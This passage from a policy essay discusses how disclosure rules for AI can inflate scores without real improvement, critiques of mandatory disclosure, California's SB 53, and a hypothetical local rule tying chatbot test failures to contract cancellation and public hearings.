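Scores can rise without any improvement in what they are supposed to measure. The Transparency Policy Project cites research that found inflated restaurant grades in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York. After Pennsylvania published death rates from heart surgery, more than half of the surgeons in one survey said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients. An AI company could likewise stop running a test it expects its model to fail, or train the model on the published test. Testing something related that the rule doesn't cover, such as advice about self-harm in Lakeland, can help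 show whether it has improved too.

### Whether transparency replaces accountability

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have called mandatory disclosure a "spectacular failure". They argue that legislators like it because it looks like action and costs the government little, while people ignore most of the information they receive. With AI, the worry is that a legislature that can't agree on limits will require reports instead, and that companies will publish them, describe themselves as regulated and do what they had planned. Wang and colleagues argue that voluntary pledges can also give the illusion of significant action.

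The criticism has some force in California, where SB 53 usually lets a developer go ahead after honestly disclosing a serious danger. But the disclosure law did not displace a stronger one. The governor had already vetoed a stronger bill, so the realistic alternative at the time may have been no law.

Disclosure has also given officials evidence they could use. Regulators used the figures on toxic releases when they wrote stricter rules and chose which factories to pursue, and banks lent more fairly because regulators could refuse their mergers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends combining publication with whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and reviewing whether existing authorities have the power to act on what they learn.

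Disclosure works only if somebody has the power to act on a bad result, so a disclosure law should state what happens after one. If a chatbot gave dangerous answers more than 5% of the time in two tests in a row, Lakeland could let schools cancel the contract without penalty and require a regulator to hold a public hearing within 30 days. The company could challenge the result at that hearing, but publishing the number wouldn't be enough to meet its obligations.
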